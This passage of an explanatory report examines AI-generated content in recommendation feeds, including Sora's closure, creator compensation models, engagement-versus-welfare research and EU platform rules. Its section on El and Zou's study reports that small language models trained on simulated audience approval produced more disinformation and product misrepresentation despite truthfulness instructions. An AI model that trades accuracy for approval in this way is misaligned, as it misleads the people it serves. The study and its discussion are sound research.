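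OpenAI explained its ranking in more detail. *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026) says the company wanted to encourage "active participation, not passive scrolling". Users could tell the recommender in ordinary language what they were in the mood for. It could also use their likes, remixes, approximate location and, unless they opted out, their ChatGPT history. In the ranking formula from the first section, OpenAI's stated aim would mean a large weight on the chance that a viewer makes a video and no weight on watch time. But the recommender could still use views and likes, and Gizmodo pointed out that users also spend time in the app when they make videos.

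OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted most users to feel, looking back over six months, that Sora had made their lives better. This standard is close to user welfare as defined here. OpenAI promised to poll users about their wellbeing but does not appear to have published any results.

The ranking that OpenAI considered best for users, which encouraged them to create, was also expensive for OpenAI. Showing an existing clip to one more person costs almost nothing, but generating a new one takes more computing. Suppose a clip costs 50 cents to generate. If users make one clip for every ten views, computing costs 5 cents a view. If they make one for every 1,000 views, it costs a twentieth of a cent.

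Vibes may have had an advantage here. Stratechery's *Sora, AI Bicycles, and Meta Disruption* applies an old rule of thumb that 90 per cent of users only watch, 9 per cent edit or share, and 1 per cent create. It matches Vibes to the watchers and Sora to those who edit or share.

### Why Sora closed

Sora reached 100,000 downloads on its first day, although people needed an invitation, and later passed a million. By January 2026 it had fallen out of the 100 most popular iPhone apps in the United States, according to Neowin's *OpenAI to shut down Sora app and APIs*.

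The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day*, summarising Wall Street Journal reporting, gives the user numbers in the table and a cost of about $1 million a day. With 500,000 users, that would be $2 per user per day. At half a cent per advertisement, OpenAI would have had to show every user 400 advertisements a day to cover the cost. At launch, its only stated plan for making money was to charge for extra videos when demand exceeded the available computing capacity. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* also describes subscription tiers, but the service still lost money.

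OpenAI announced Sora's closure on 24 March 2026. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) explains that leading AI companies were short of computing power and that OpenAI wanted to use its share for business products. The Decoder also cites copyright problems and worries inside the company that low-quality videos would damage its brand. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 24 September as the date outside developers lose access to the model.

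Sora's decline is therefore weak evidence on whether a feed can keep its users without maximising watch time. People may have left because the novelty wore off, and OpenAI had reason to close the app even if its remaining users were happy with the ranking.

### Generating items that nobody asked for

On Vibes and Sora, a person asks for each video and the recommender chooses among the results. A platform could instead decide what to generate and put it straight into the feed. Meta has tried this at least twice, on a small scale.

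Meta had earlier tried AI-run accounts on Facebook and Instagram that posted generated content. In late 2024 Meta executive Connor Hayes told the Financial Times that the company planned many more AI characters, which would have their own profiles and be able to "generate and share content". Fortune (2025) reported that users then found the existing accounts and criticised their posts and how they presented themselves, and that Meta deleted them. 404 Media's *Meta's AI Profiles Are Indistinguishable From Terrible Spam That Took Over Facebook* describes those accounts as old, unsuccessful and in many cases already inactive.

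In June 2026 the journalist Robert Hart found a "For You" section in the Meta AI app that suggested clickbait headlines. When a user tapped one, the app wrote the story and generated a picture for it. Hart's *Meta made its own AI-generated clickbait news feed* reports that Meta agreed to withdraw the feature after The Verge asked about it. Meta called the feature a limited test, according to AI Directory.

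No large platform seems to fill a video or image feed this way at scale. Google's AI Overviews are perhaps the nearest equivalent, since Google decides when to write one, but only after a user searches. Meta has the technology. Its *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video* presents generators for images and for video with sound, and the image model can draw on Instagram for social context. Cost is probably a larger obstacle than technology, at least for video.

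### What an advertising-funded platform gains

A platform that shares advertising income with creators keeps their share when it shows its own content instead of theirs. Since 2023, YouTube's standard terms have given creators 55 per cent of the advertising income from ordinary videos and 45 per cent of the income allocated to creators from Shorts, its short vertical videos. Instagram and Facebook pay creators nothing for most posts. The table compares the three cases for content that attracts $10 of advertising.

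| | YouTube, ordinary videos | YouTube Shorts | A feed that pays nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creator receives | $5.50 | $4.50 | $0 |
| Platform keeps | $4.50 | $5.50 | $10 |
| Advertising its own clip must attract to match this, before computing | $4.50 | $5.50 | $10 |

The Shorts figures are based on the assumption that YouTube keeps the advertising income from its own clips instead of adding it to the pool that creators share. YouTube saves nothing on AI-made clips that creators post under the same revenue terms as other clips, just as Spotify saves nothing on AI songs that outsiders upload.

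For now, computing costs make it unattractive for platforms to generate videos that users haven't requested. Suppose 1,000 views on Shorts bring in 20 cents of advertising revenue, of which creators would receive 9 cents. A clip that costs 50 cents to generate then needs about 5,600 views before the avoided creator payments cover that cost. Text and still images cost much less to generate, which may be why Meta used them in its test.

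A platform that pays creators nothing has no such saving, so its own clip has to bring in more advertising revenue than the post it replaces. For a popular clip, the increase needed can be tiny. At the same 20 cents per 1,000 views, a million views bring in $200, so 50 cents of computing adds only 0.25 per cent to what the clip must earn. The more likely gains are a larger supply of videos and a closer match to each viewer's tastes, since a recommender can otherwise show only what people have already made.

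Platforms can also learn what people want from their prompts. A user who asks for a surfing beagle gives clearer information than one who watches a dog video to the end. Meta can use people's activity in its AI products to personalise content and advertisements.

This incentive needn't favour the cheapest content. It favours whatever holds attention, whether a person or a model made it. In July 2026 Meta reported that better recommendations had increased the time people spent on Instagram, according to Mehrotra (2026), in *Meta used AI to make your Instagram feed harder to quit*. Users of a free service can't respond to a worse feed by paying less, as subscribers do in the royalty-gap model, so they can only use it less. If they keep watching videos they later regret, the platform loses nothing. (Generators trained directly on audience response could make this worse, and the next section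 discusses them.)

Meta's latest labelling rules are consistent with wanting to keep its supply of AI content. On 2 December 2026, Instagram and Facebook announced that they would limit the reach of realistic AI-generated content that creators had not labelled. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, notes that labelled content remains welcome and that obviously unreal content needs no label. Creators whose posts lose reach can recover it by disclosing that they used AI, whereas on Spotify an artist who discloses being an AI persona loses recommendations. Meta's rule therefore gives creators more reason to disclose, but only if Meta can reliably detect unlabelled AI content.

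### Creators' reactions on two Chinese art platforms

A larger supply of generated images helps a platform less if its human creators leave. Hongxian Huang, Runshan Fu and Anindya Ghose studied this risk on two Chinese platforms for visual art. Lofter launched an AI image generator, while Graffiti Kingdom banned AI-generated artwork. The researchers treated each decision as a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes people's circumstances much as a trial might.

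Creators became less active on Lofter after the generator arrived and more active on Graffiti Kingdom after the ban. Neither NYU Stern's *When Adding is Subtracting* (2026), a summary of the published study, nor Fu's *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior* (2026) gives effect sizes. Fu adds only that the rise on Graffiti Kingdom occurred "at least in the short term". These summaries give the direction of the changes but not their size or duration, so they don't establish whether Lofter's generator brought in more activity than it drove away.

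The opposite reactions make it less likely that a general decline in online art explains the result on Lofter. But they don't show that artists moved from one platform to the other, because the two events were separate.

On Lofter, productive and popular creators reduced their posting most, as did those who disliked AI or also posted elsewhere. An average across all creators could therefore understate the damage. Suppose the most popular tenth of creators make 20 per cent of the posts and attract 60 per cent of the views. If they post 20 per cent less and everyone else posts 5 per cent less, total posts fall by 8 per cent, but the missing posts would have attracted 14 per cent of the views.

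In their own posts, creators worried about being replaced, about low-quality work and about copyright. Only some of these worries concern lost income. An illustrator may leave a platform because its generator seems disrespectful, even if it never takes any of their viewers. A clear policy on consent might bring that illustrator back where payment might not. YouTube creators with a large advertising income would probably find it harder to leave than artists who post for recognition.

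### Deciding whether to share work with the generator

Two recent models examine what payment could achieve. In Keinan and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Strategic Content Creation with GenAI*, a platform runs its own generator, which depends on creators' work. Each creator *i* chooses the quality of that work, xᵢ, and how much of it to let the generator use, sᵢ, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The generator's quality is

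Q = α(x₁s₁ + x₂s₂ + … + xₙsₙ)

where α measures how efficiently it uses the work. Viewers divide their attention in proportion to quality, so the generator takes attention from everyone. In return, the platform pays creators a fraction ρ (rho) of the income from generated content, divided according to how much quality each has shared.

Sharing earns a creator part of that payment but strengthens a competitor. The creator gains from sharing when

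ρ > xᵢ / (total human quality + α × quality shared by others)

The right-hand side is larger for creators with a large share of the audience, because they lose more attention to a better generator, so they need a higher payment to agree.

Take four creators with qualities 4, 3, 2 and 1, and let α be 1 and ρ be 0.26. Total advertising income is 100.

| Creator's quality | Payment rate needed if nobody else shares | Income if nobody shares | Income if everyone shares |
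|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.40 | 40 | 25.2 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 30 | 18.9 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 20 | 12.6 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 10 | 6.3 |
| Platform's income from generated content | | 0 | 37 |

At first, only the two smallest creators want to share. Once they do, the generator has a quality of 3, and the rate the next creator needs in order to share falls from 0.30 to 3/13, or about 0.23. That creator now shares too, which lowers the rate the largest creator needs to 4/16, or 0.25, just below what the platform pays. All four end up sharing, and each earns 37 per cent less than if none had. Keinan and Ben-Porat compare this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone makes their best individual choice and ends up worse off.

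The example keeps quality fixed, but in the full model creators can also put less effort into their work. When everyone shares, each creator earns (1 + αρ)/(1 + α) of what the same work would have earned without the generator (63 per cent in the example), so the reward for quality falls too. A platform that pays too little eventually loses visitors, which gives it a reason to raise ρ. If any rate leads all creators to share willingly, Keinan and Ben-Porat's method finds one that earns the platform close to the most it can under that condition.

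The model assumes that only human work attracts visitors and that the generator is worthless if no creators share their work. The second assumption gives creators more power than they usually have. An image generator already trained on millions of pictures keeps most of its abilities when one illustrator opts out, much as Google can write an AI Overview without one of ten similar websites. The model also leaves out computing costs and the recommender's ability to steer users toward generated content. Because the modeled platform earns money only from that content, it would have a strong motive to steer users if it could.

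Shutterstock, which licenses stock images, has a fund that pays contributors for work used in AI training. Chaimanowong (2026) warns in *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* that if a platform can't detect generated images, paying by volume can encourage people to submit them in bulk.

### Paying for what the generator rarely makes

Chaimanowong's own proposal avoids the detection problem by paying for types of content that viewers want and creators undersupply, regardless of how the content was made. In the model, everyone can use the same generator. Each creator can make one item for a particular taste by hand at some cost, generate one of random type for free, or make nothing. Because the generator produces some types more often than viewers want them, there is too much content on popular subjects and too little on others.

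If p is the share of viewers who want a type of content and q is the supply of it, a creator earns

(1 − γ)(p/q)^α

per item. Here γ is the platform's share of income, and α now measures how strongly scarcity raises earnings. The platform earns most when supply matches demand.

Imagine 1,000 creators and 1,000 viewers. Half the viewers want mainstream clips and half want niche ones. The generator makes mainstream clips 80 per cent of the time. Making a clip by hand costs 6.5 cents, α is 0.5, and the platform keeps 90 cents of every dollar.

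| | No generator | Generator, no extra payment | Generator, 5.2 cents per niche clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Niche clips | 500 | 200 | 360 |
| Clips made by hand | 1,000 | 0 | 200 |
| Platform's income | $900 | $854 | $891 |
| Extra payments to creators | $0 | $0 | $19 |
| Platform's profit | $900 | $854 | $872 |

Without the extra payment, a niche clip earns its creator 15.8 cents, or 9.3 cents after the cost of making it by hand. Using the generator earns 9.5 cents on average, so everyone uses it. With the payment, 200 creators return to handmade work. Because the scheme doesn't rely on a detector, the payment also goes to 160 generated clips that happen to be niche.

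Such a payment doesn't always benefit the platform. If the platform kept only half of each dollar and handmade clips cost 32.5 cents to make, so that creators' income and costs both rose fivefold, the payments needed to attract handmade work would cost more than they brought in. A platform that already shares much of its income may have less to gain from these payments than one that pays creators little. Chaimanowong also cites work by Luo, Manzoor and Yang (2025) in which compensation benefits creators but the platform earns most without it.

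In the model, clips differ only by type, and viewers like generated and handmade clips of the same type equally. Each creator can make only one item, although music uploads to Deezer show how quickly generators can increase volume. Perhaps the least realistic assumption is that creators can't choose what the generator makes. People on Vibes can ask for a surfing beagle, and if the generator reliably produces one, niche clips become less scarce and the platform has less reason to pay anyone to make them by hand.

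## Ranking for what users value instead of what they click

Paying for niche clips can change what a feed can offer, but the recommender still has to estimate which clips are good for each viewer, mostly from engagement. Even a platform that ignored its own costs and aimed only to please its users could serve them badly, because people often click on things they would not choose on reflection.

### When longer sessions leave users worse off

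In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a platform that ranks by clicks to a party host whose guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away.

In their model, a user sees one item after another and has two sets of preferences, considered and impulsive. By the user's considered judgement, each item is worth *v* on average, and watching it costs *W*, the value of doing something else. After each item the user stays interested with probability *q*. Once interest ends, further items are worth nothing. But with probability *p* an item triggers an impulse to see one more, and the user can leave only when no impulse comes. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the content's "moreishness". On average,

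session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the part of the session the user wants, and the second covers the part the user spends failing to stop. In this example, *v* is 2 and *W* is 1.

| | Items per session | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| q = 0.8, p = 0 | 5 | 5 |
| q = 0.8, p = 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| q = 0.8, p = 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| q = 0.8, p = 0.85 | 0 | 0 |
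| q = 0.89, p = 0 | 9 | 9 |

As the content gets more moreish, sessions grow longer and users get less out of them. At *p* = 0.85 a visit would leave users worse off than staying away, so they quit, and engagement collapses after its steady climb. In the last row, the content holds people's interest for longer without their acting on impulse. Sessions are as long as in the third row, but welfare is nine times as high, so the platform can't tell from session length alone which of the two kinds of content it is offering.

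Moreish content isn't always bad for users, since a gripping series may also be a good one. Suppose value rises with moreishness, so that *v* = 2 + *p*. Welfare then peaks at about 6.5, when *p* is 0.55 and sessions last about six items. A platform that maximised session length would raise *p* to about 0.9, where sessions last between 14 and 15 items and welfare is zero.

In the model, users know what a visit is worth to them and stay away when that value is negative. People who underestimate how long they will scroll would keep coming back, so a real platform could sacrifice more of their welfare than the modeled one without losing them. The model also defines welfare by users' considered judgment, so someone who laughs for an hour and disapproves afterwards counts as having lost the hour.

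### What Twitter's ranking selected

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) audited Twitter, now X, in February 2023 to see how far engagement departs from what people say they want. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 American users, and the researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts each user followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, reporting the emotions in each tweet, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

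The table compares the algorithm's choices with the chronological ones in standard deviations, which measure how widely the ratings vary. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 is a medium one.

| | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
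| Reader wants tweets like this | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the service. But users liked the tweets it chose only slightly more than those in a plain list of recent tweets, and they liked its political tweets less than the list's. The algorithm left readers feeling more anger, sadness and anxiety, and also more happiness. Milli and colleagues had expected it to leave them happier and calmer, on the theory that pleasant feeds bring people back.

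The researchers then built each reader a third feed from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that the reader most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed, but nearly all of the improvement came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's feed, and readers' opinions of the two sides did not differ significantly between the feeds.

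Some people, after reflection, want to read insults aimed at their opponents, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to fix recommenders by asking users what they want. Milli and colleagues found a partial remedy in the many tweets that had the same rating. When they broke these ties in favour of less hostile tweets instead of at random, hostility fell sharply and readers saw no more of their own side than before. But the researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to rank, and the engagement algorithm had chosen about half of them. A platform could search thousands of candidates for civil posts by opponents.

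### Changing real feeds

The audit measured people's reactions to single tweets. Several later experiments changed whole feeds and measured the effect on affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other. Experiments on Facebook and Instagram had found no such effect from chronological feeds, fewer reshared posts or fewer posts from like-minded sources.

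In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) got a different result on X by targeting hostile posts directly. They ran two parallel experiments over ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign, with 1,256 participants in total. They used a language model to identify posts that expressed partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes, then moved those posts up the feed for some participants and down for others. This changed affective polarization by about 2 points on a 100-point scale.

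*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test so far. A browser extension changed the feeds of American users on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. The analysis covers 9,386 people, randomly assigned to their normal feeds or to one of five alternative rankers. Three of the rankers came from a competition among researchers. The rankers raised posts that showed compassion or reasoning, lowered insulting ones, or added material such as news from reliable sources.

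Across all five rankers, the gap between feelings towards the two parties shrank by about 1.5 points. That is roughly how much the gap grows in two and a half years in the United States, on average, but the effect on the researchers' broader index was only 0.027 standard deviations. With ten main outcomes, one result of this statistical strength could be due to chance. However, the effect was in the same direction for all five rankers and similar in size to that in Piccardi's experiment, so it is probably real but small.

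Users' daily time fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 minutes on X. So a platform can't assume that its current ranking already holds as much attention as possible, or that a less divisive feed must reduce the time users spend. The researchers don't know why X differed.

Users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms with the new feeds, by 0.038 standard deviations, and the feeds had no effect on their wellbeing. The decline was largest with the ranker that added news and the one that showed posts contradicting political stereotypes. The ranker that raised constructive posts and lowered toxic ones reduced polarisation by about as much as the added news did, without a significant decline in experience. Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests that more news about the other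 party may be depressing, and that the team had little chance to test the rankers on users first.

The five rankers were designed to promote the researchers' idea of a healthier public conversation, not to give individuals what they value. Such a feed can be worth having even if its readers enjoy it a little less, but someone other than the reader has to decide that it is. The experiment also covered only desktop computers, and 62 per cent of participants were Democrats or leaned Democratic. Members of the team are now building open recommenders for Bluesky, a smaller social network, where people could choose such feeds for themselves.

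Returning to a chronological feed may not undo an algorithm's effects. According to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) studied nearly 5,000 Americans who used either the algorithmic or the chronological feed on X for seven weeks in 2023. Switching the algorithm on increased engagement and moved people's opinions in a conservative direction on several issues, but switching it off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues explain that people had started following conservative activists the algorithm showed them, and kept following them after it was switched off. The accounts people follow therefore depend partly on past rankings, and the songs they have saved presumably do too.

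### What a profit-maximising ranking costs customers

These experiments measured attention and attitudes. In *Welfare Properties of Profit Maximizing Recommender Systems*, Zhang, Ferreira and colleagues (2021) measured the conflict between platform and user in money. They worked with a telecommunications company that rents films through its television service. For six months, more than 600,000 households had a new menu called "Good Deals", with 15 popular films chosen and ordered at random for each household. Households were also randomly assigned to pay the normal price or get a discount that averaged 25 per cent.

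Customers were less sensitive to price for the two leftmost films, which they saw first. For households with the standard subscription, a 10 per cent price rise reduced rentals by about 7 per cent in those two positions and by almost 8 per cent elsewhere. The company can therefore earn more by putting certain films on the left, and these aren't always the ones that would benefit customers most.

Zhang and colleagues used these estimates to simulate 1,000 menus of 15 films, each arranged in the order that was best for profit, for customers or for the two combined.

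| Ranking for profit, compared with the best possible order | Average loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer surplus | 8.44% | 28.7% |
| Total welfare (consumer surplus plus profit) | 2.07% | 12.2% |

The loss in total welfare is smaller than the loss to customers because much of what customers lose goes to the company as profit. Ranking for customers would reduce the company's profit by 7.17 per cent on average, so it has a substantial reason not to rank that way.

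Customers would have trouble noticing the 8.44 per cent loss from the profit-maximising order, because it is measured against an order that nobody has offered them. In the simulations, the profit-maximising order was as good for them as a list of bestsellers, a list of top-rated films or recommendations by genre. A company that recommended only well-rated films to protect its reputation would reduce the loss a little.

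I would treat 8.44 per cent as a rough indication. Despite the number of households, the menu produced only 2,238 rentals. The difference in price sensitivity came mainly from the first four months, which suggests that customers learned to distrust the prominent positions. Customers also paid for each film separately. On a subscription service they would see no price, so this mechanism would not operate, although the royalty gap could take its place.

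### Measures other than engagement

To rank for user welfare, a platform would need a way to measure it. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) reviews the options. Its contributors included researchers from Meta, Google and Spotify as well as universities, so it reflects industry practice better than most academic work does. The table lists the main measures and methods it discusses.

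| Approach | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | The platform ranks by predicted clicks, viewing time and so on | Other things affect behaviour too. Slow readers, for instance, seem more satisfied than they are |
| Surveys | The platform asks some users whether an item was worth their time | Answers are scarce, and depend on wording and on what people think sounds good |
| Predicted survey answers | A model estimates from behaviour how each user would reply | Predictions can drift away from real answers |
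| Human annotation | Paid raters or editors label items, for example as informative or misleading | Labels are expensive, and raters often disagree |
| User controls | People choose topics or ask to see less of something | Most controls attract only a few per cent of users |
| Long-term optimisation | The software plans a whole sequence of recommendations | Users can take three to six months to adapt, and the software may learn to change their tastes |
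| Learned weights | The platform sets the weight of common actions by how well they predict a rarer, more trusted one | Someone has to decide which action to trust |

In one experiment that the review cites, people were more satisfied when they had user controls, even though the controls had random effects. A platform could therefore raise satisfaction by adding a control that does nothing.

Predicted survey answers look most useful to me, because they combine the honesty of direct answers with the quantity of behavioural data. YouTube and other services already use them, although Stray, Halevy and colleagues found almost no public research on how well they work. In a ranking formula, the prediction is another weighted term. In the first section's example, a margin weight of 0.1 put the first-party track ahead of the licensed one by 0.66 to 0.63. If the model predicts that 70 per cent of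 listeners would call the licensed track worth their time, against 60 per cent for the other, and that prediction has a weight of 0.5, the licensed track wins by 0.98 to 0.96. The platform could undo this by raising the margin weight slightly, so a better measure of welfare helps only if the platform also limits how much profit can count against it.

All of these measures are stand-ins for what the platform cares about, and a stand-in tends to become less accurate once people or software start working to raise it. This is Goodhart's law. For example, school test scores measure what pupils know less accurately once teachers teach to the test.

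### From choosing content to making it

A recommender can only choose among existing items, but someone using a generator can make a thousand versions of a song and keep the one with the highest score, or train the generator to produce high-scoring songs. Kleinberg and colleagues thought it would stretch their party metaphor to imagine a host who could "bioengineer chips", but a platform with a generator is close to being such a host.

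Suppose each item's score is its true value to the user plus an unrelated error. Both follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Since value and error vary equally, a high score is, on average, half value and half error.

| Items to choose from | Score of the best item | Its expected true value | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
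| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

With more songs to choose from, the top-scoring song's value to users falls further short of its score, because selecting by score favors songs whose scores are too high by chance as well as songs that are good. Users still gain, since the song chosen from 1,000 is worth twice as much to them as the one chosen from 10. An imperfect score is therefore not in itself a reason to object to a larger supply.

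However, simply adding more items to a large catalogue helps little. On the same assumptions, going from 100 million items to 200 million raises the expected value of the best item from about 4.0 to 4.1. Making many candidates is also expensive. At 3 cents a song, as in the earlier examples, 1,000 candidates cost $30. A platform that saved 0.3 cents in royalties per play would need 10,000 plays of the winning song to recover that.

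More choice can hurt users when the scores used for ranking occasionally contain enormous errors. Suppose one item in 1,000 has a flaw that adds 10 to its score and nothing to its value, such as a thumbnail that nearly everyone taps and then regrets. A set of 10 items rarely contains a flawed one, and the top-scoring item has an expected value of about 1.08. A set of 1,000 contains at least one flawed item 63 per cent of the time, and when it does, a flawed item almost always ranks first. The expected value of the top-scoring item falls to 0.97, so users do slightly worse even though the set is a hundred times larger.

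An error distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme errors are much more common than under a bell curve. When large errors follow a power law, for instance, the highest scores come almost entirely from error. As the number of items grows, the expected value of the top-scoring item eventually falls back to that of an item picked at random.

Training a generator on the score is riskier than picking from a random batch, because the errors are no longer a matter of luck. If the score rewards a cheap trick, training makes the trick more common. Say that a generator can add quality, *a*, or bait, *b*, and that a user's value is *a* − *b* while the score is *a* + *wb*. The generator has a limited capacity to add either, a² + b² = r², where *r* grows with training. The item with the highest score is then worth

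value = r(1 − w)/√(1 + w²)

If the score weights bait half as much as quality (*w* = 0.5), the item is worth 0.45*r*, and more training makes users better off. If it weights bait twice as much as quality (*w* = 2), the item is worth −0.45*r*, and the same training makes users worse off at the same rate. The platform sees the score rise in both cases.

### Training models for an audience's approval

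In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tried this kind of training on two small language models, Qwen and Llama, each with about 8 billion parameters. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people chose between them. Another language model played these people, using a different personality for each.

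El and Zou then trained each model on the versions that most of the audience preferred. In a second method, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of both versions. After training, another language model checked new texts for several kinds of harm, and human evaluators validated these checks. The table gives the percentage of texts with each kind of harm before and after training with the second method.

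| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresenting the product | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |

Results got worse in nine of the ten comparisons, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the figure in the news article was at least 78.

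The paper's most striking figure is a 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation on social media, which reflects an increase from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent of Qwen's posts. That is a serious change, but more than 95 per cent of the posts still passed the check. Llama's disinformation on the same task fell by more than a quarter while its posts became more popular, so approval and accuracy don't always conflict. Qwen's sales pitches became less honest with almost no gain in sales: the trained model won only 50.5 per cent of contests against the original. Some of the harm may therefore come from the training rather than from anything the audience rewarded.

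A simulated audience might approve of things that real people would not. El and Zou tested Llama's sales pitches on human participants, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56 per cent). This is evidence that training made the pitches more persuasive, but only for one task and one model. The comparison didn't test whether buyers would have been happy with the product, which is what matters for user welfare. Both models are also small by the standards of late 2026, and larger ones might follow the instruction to be truthful more reliably, or violate it in subtler ways.

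No published study seems to have trained a generator on real users' engagement and later asked those users whether they were glad of what they watched or heard. A platform could do this without much difficulty by keeping one survey question out of the training data and asking it of a random sample of users after each round of training. If the actual answers fell while the score kept rising, that would prove something had gone wrong. A widening gap between predicted and actual answers would not be enough, because in the example with normal errors that gap doubles while users gain.

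## European rules on self-preferencing and recommender disclosure

The Digital Markets Act bars a few very large companies from ranking their own products above similar ones from competitors. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain how their recommenders work, and the AI Act requires developers to mark generated content. However, no EU law appears to require a platform that trains a content generator on engagement to ask users whether they are happy with the results.

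A hypothetical music service has 60 million monthly users in the EU. It trains its own model, uses it to generate several thousand quiet instrumental tracks, and credits them to invented pianists. It then puts them on its sleep playlists in place of licensed recordings. It owes no royalties on its own tracks, and its contracts allow it to keep the saving.

| | Does the law cover the service? | Does it forbid the playlists? | What must the service tell listeners? |
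|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Markets Act | No | No | Nothing |
| Digital Services Act | Probably only in part | No | The main parameters of its recommender, in its terms and conditions |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Yes, because it built the model and uses it | No | Often nothing, but it must label deep fakes |

### Who may not favour their own products

Article 6(5) of the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) forbids a "gatekeeper" from treating its own products and services more favourably in ranking than similar ones from other companies. The ban also covers crawling and indexing, which are how a search engine finds and stores pages, so a search engine can't evade the ban by never collecting a competitor's page. The Act defines ranking as relative prominence, regardless of the technology used and even if users see only one result. An automatically chosen next song would fit that definition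 if the Act covered music services.

The Act has no exception for favouritism that leaves users better off, so Amazon couldn't defend a ranking by citing the finding that shoppers gain nothing when its brands move down the page. The Act also has no exception for markets where compulsory neutrality would lower quality, as in Aridor and Gonçalves's model. A gatekeeper can ask the Commission to suspend a duty if exceptional circumstances beyond its control mean that complying would endanger the viability of its EU business.

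The Commission presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it passes tests of size and reach. Its EU turnover must have been at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or its average market value at least €75 billion in the last one. It must also offer the same core platform service in at least three member states, and for three years that service must have had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. A company can contest the presumption, as Apple did for its advertising and maps services. The Commission agreed that neither should be designated (European Commission, *Commission finds that Apple Ads and Apple Maps should not be designated*, 2026).

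In May 2026 the European Commission's *Gatekeepers Portal* listed 23 services belonging to Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. Spotify and Netflix were not on the list and do not appear to have been added since. The Commission has also told Amazon and Microsoft that, in its preliminary view, their cloud services should be on the list, according to its *What is the Digital Markets Act (DMA)*.

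Spotify may well be large enough to qualify, but the Act covers only ten kinds of core platform service. The list includes search engines, social networks, video-sharing platforms and operating systems, but not streaming of licensed music or films. The closest category is online intermediation, which covers services that help businesses deal directly with consumers. It probably doesn't fit Spotify, because subscribers buy access from Spotify and not from a record label. The EU would have to amend the list to bring the imaginary music service under Article 6(5).

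According to the European Commission, even gatekeepers have these duties only for the services it has designated. It has designated Apple's App Store but not Apple Music. Apple could therefore fill Apple Music's sleep playlists with generated tracks without breaking Article 6(5), but it couldn't favour Apple Music over Spotify in the App Store's rankings.

YouTube is also on the list. If Google generated eight-hour videos of rainfall and ranked them above similar videos by creators, Article 6(5) would probably apply. For the article to apply, the Commission would have to treat Google's videos as a product or service in their own right, which seems plausible because it took this view of Google's solitaire game.

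### Does a royalty saving count as a main parameter?

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) applies its recommender rules to online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces, which store information supplied by users and make it public at their request. A music service probably qualifies for the podcasts and playlists that its users upload or publish. Recordings licensed from a label fit the definition less well, and tracks from the service's own model don't fit at all, because no user supplied them. A service that generated its entire catalogue might therefore have no duty to explain its recommender, even though it would fully control both the catalogue and the recommendations.

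Under Article 27 of the Digital Services Act, an online platform must set out its recommender's main parameters in its terms and conditions, in plain language. These include the criteria that matter most in determining what users see, and the reasons for their relative importance. If the platform offers several ways of ordering content, users must be able to switch between them easily from the place where the ranking appears. The Act defines recommender systems as at least partly automated, so the term covers software that suggests a hand-compiled playlist to listeners but not the playlist itself.

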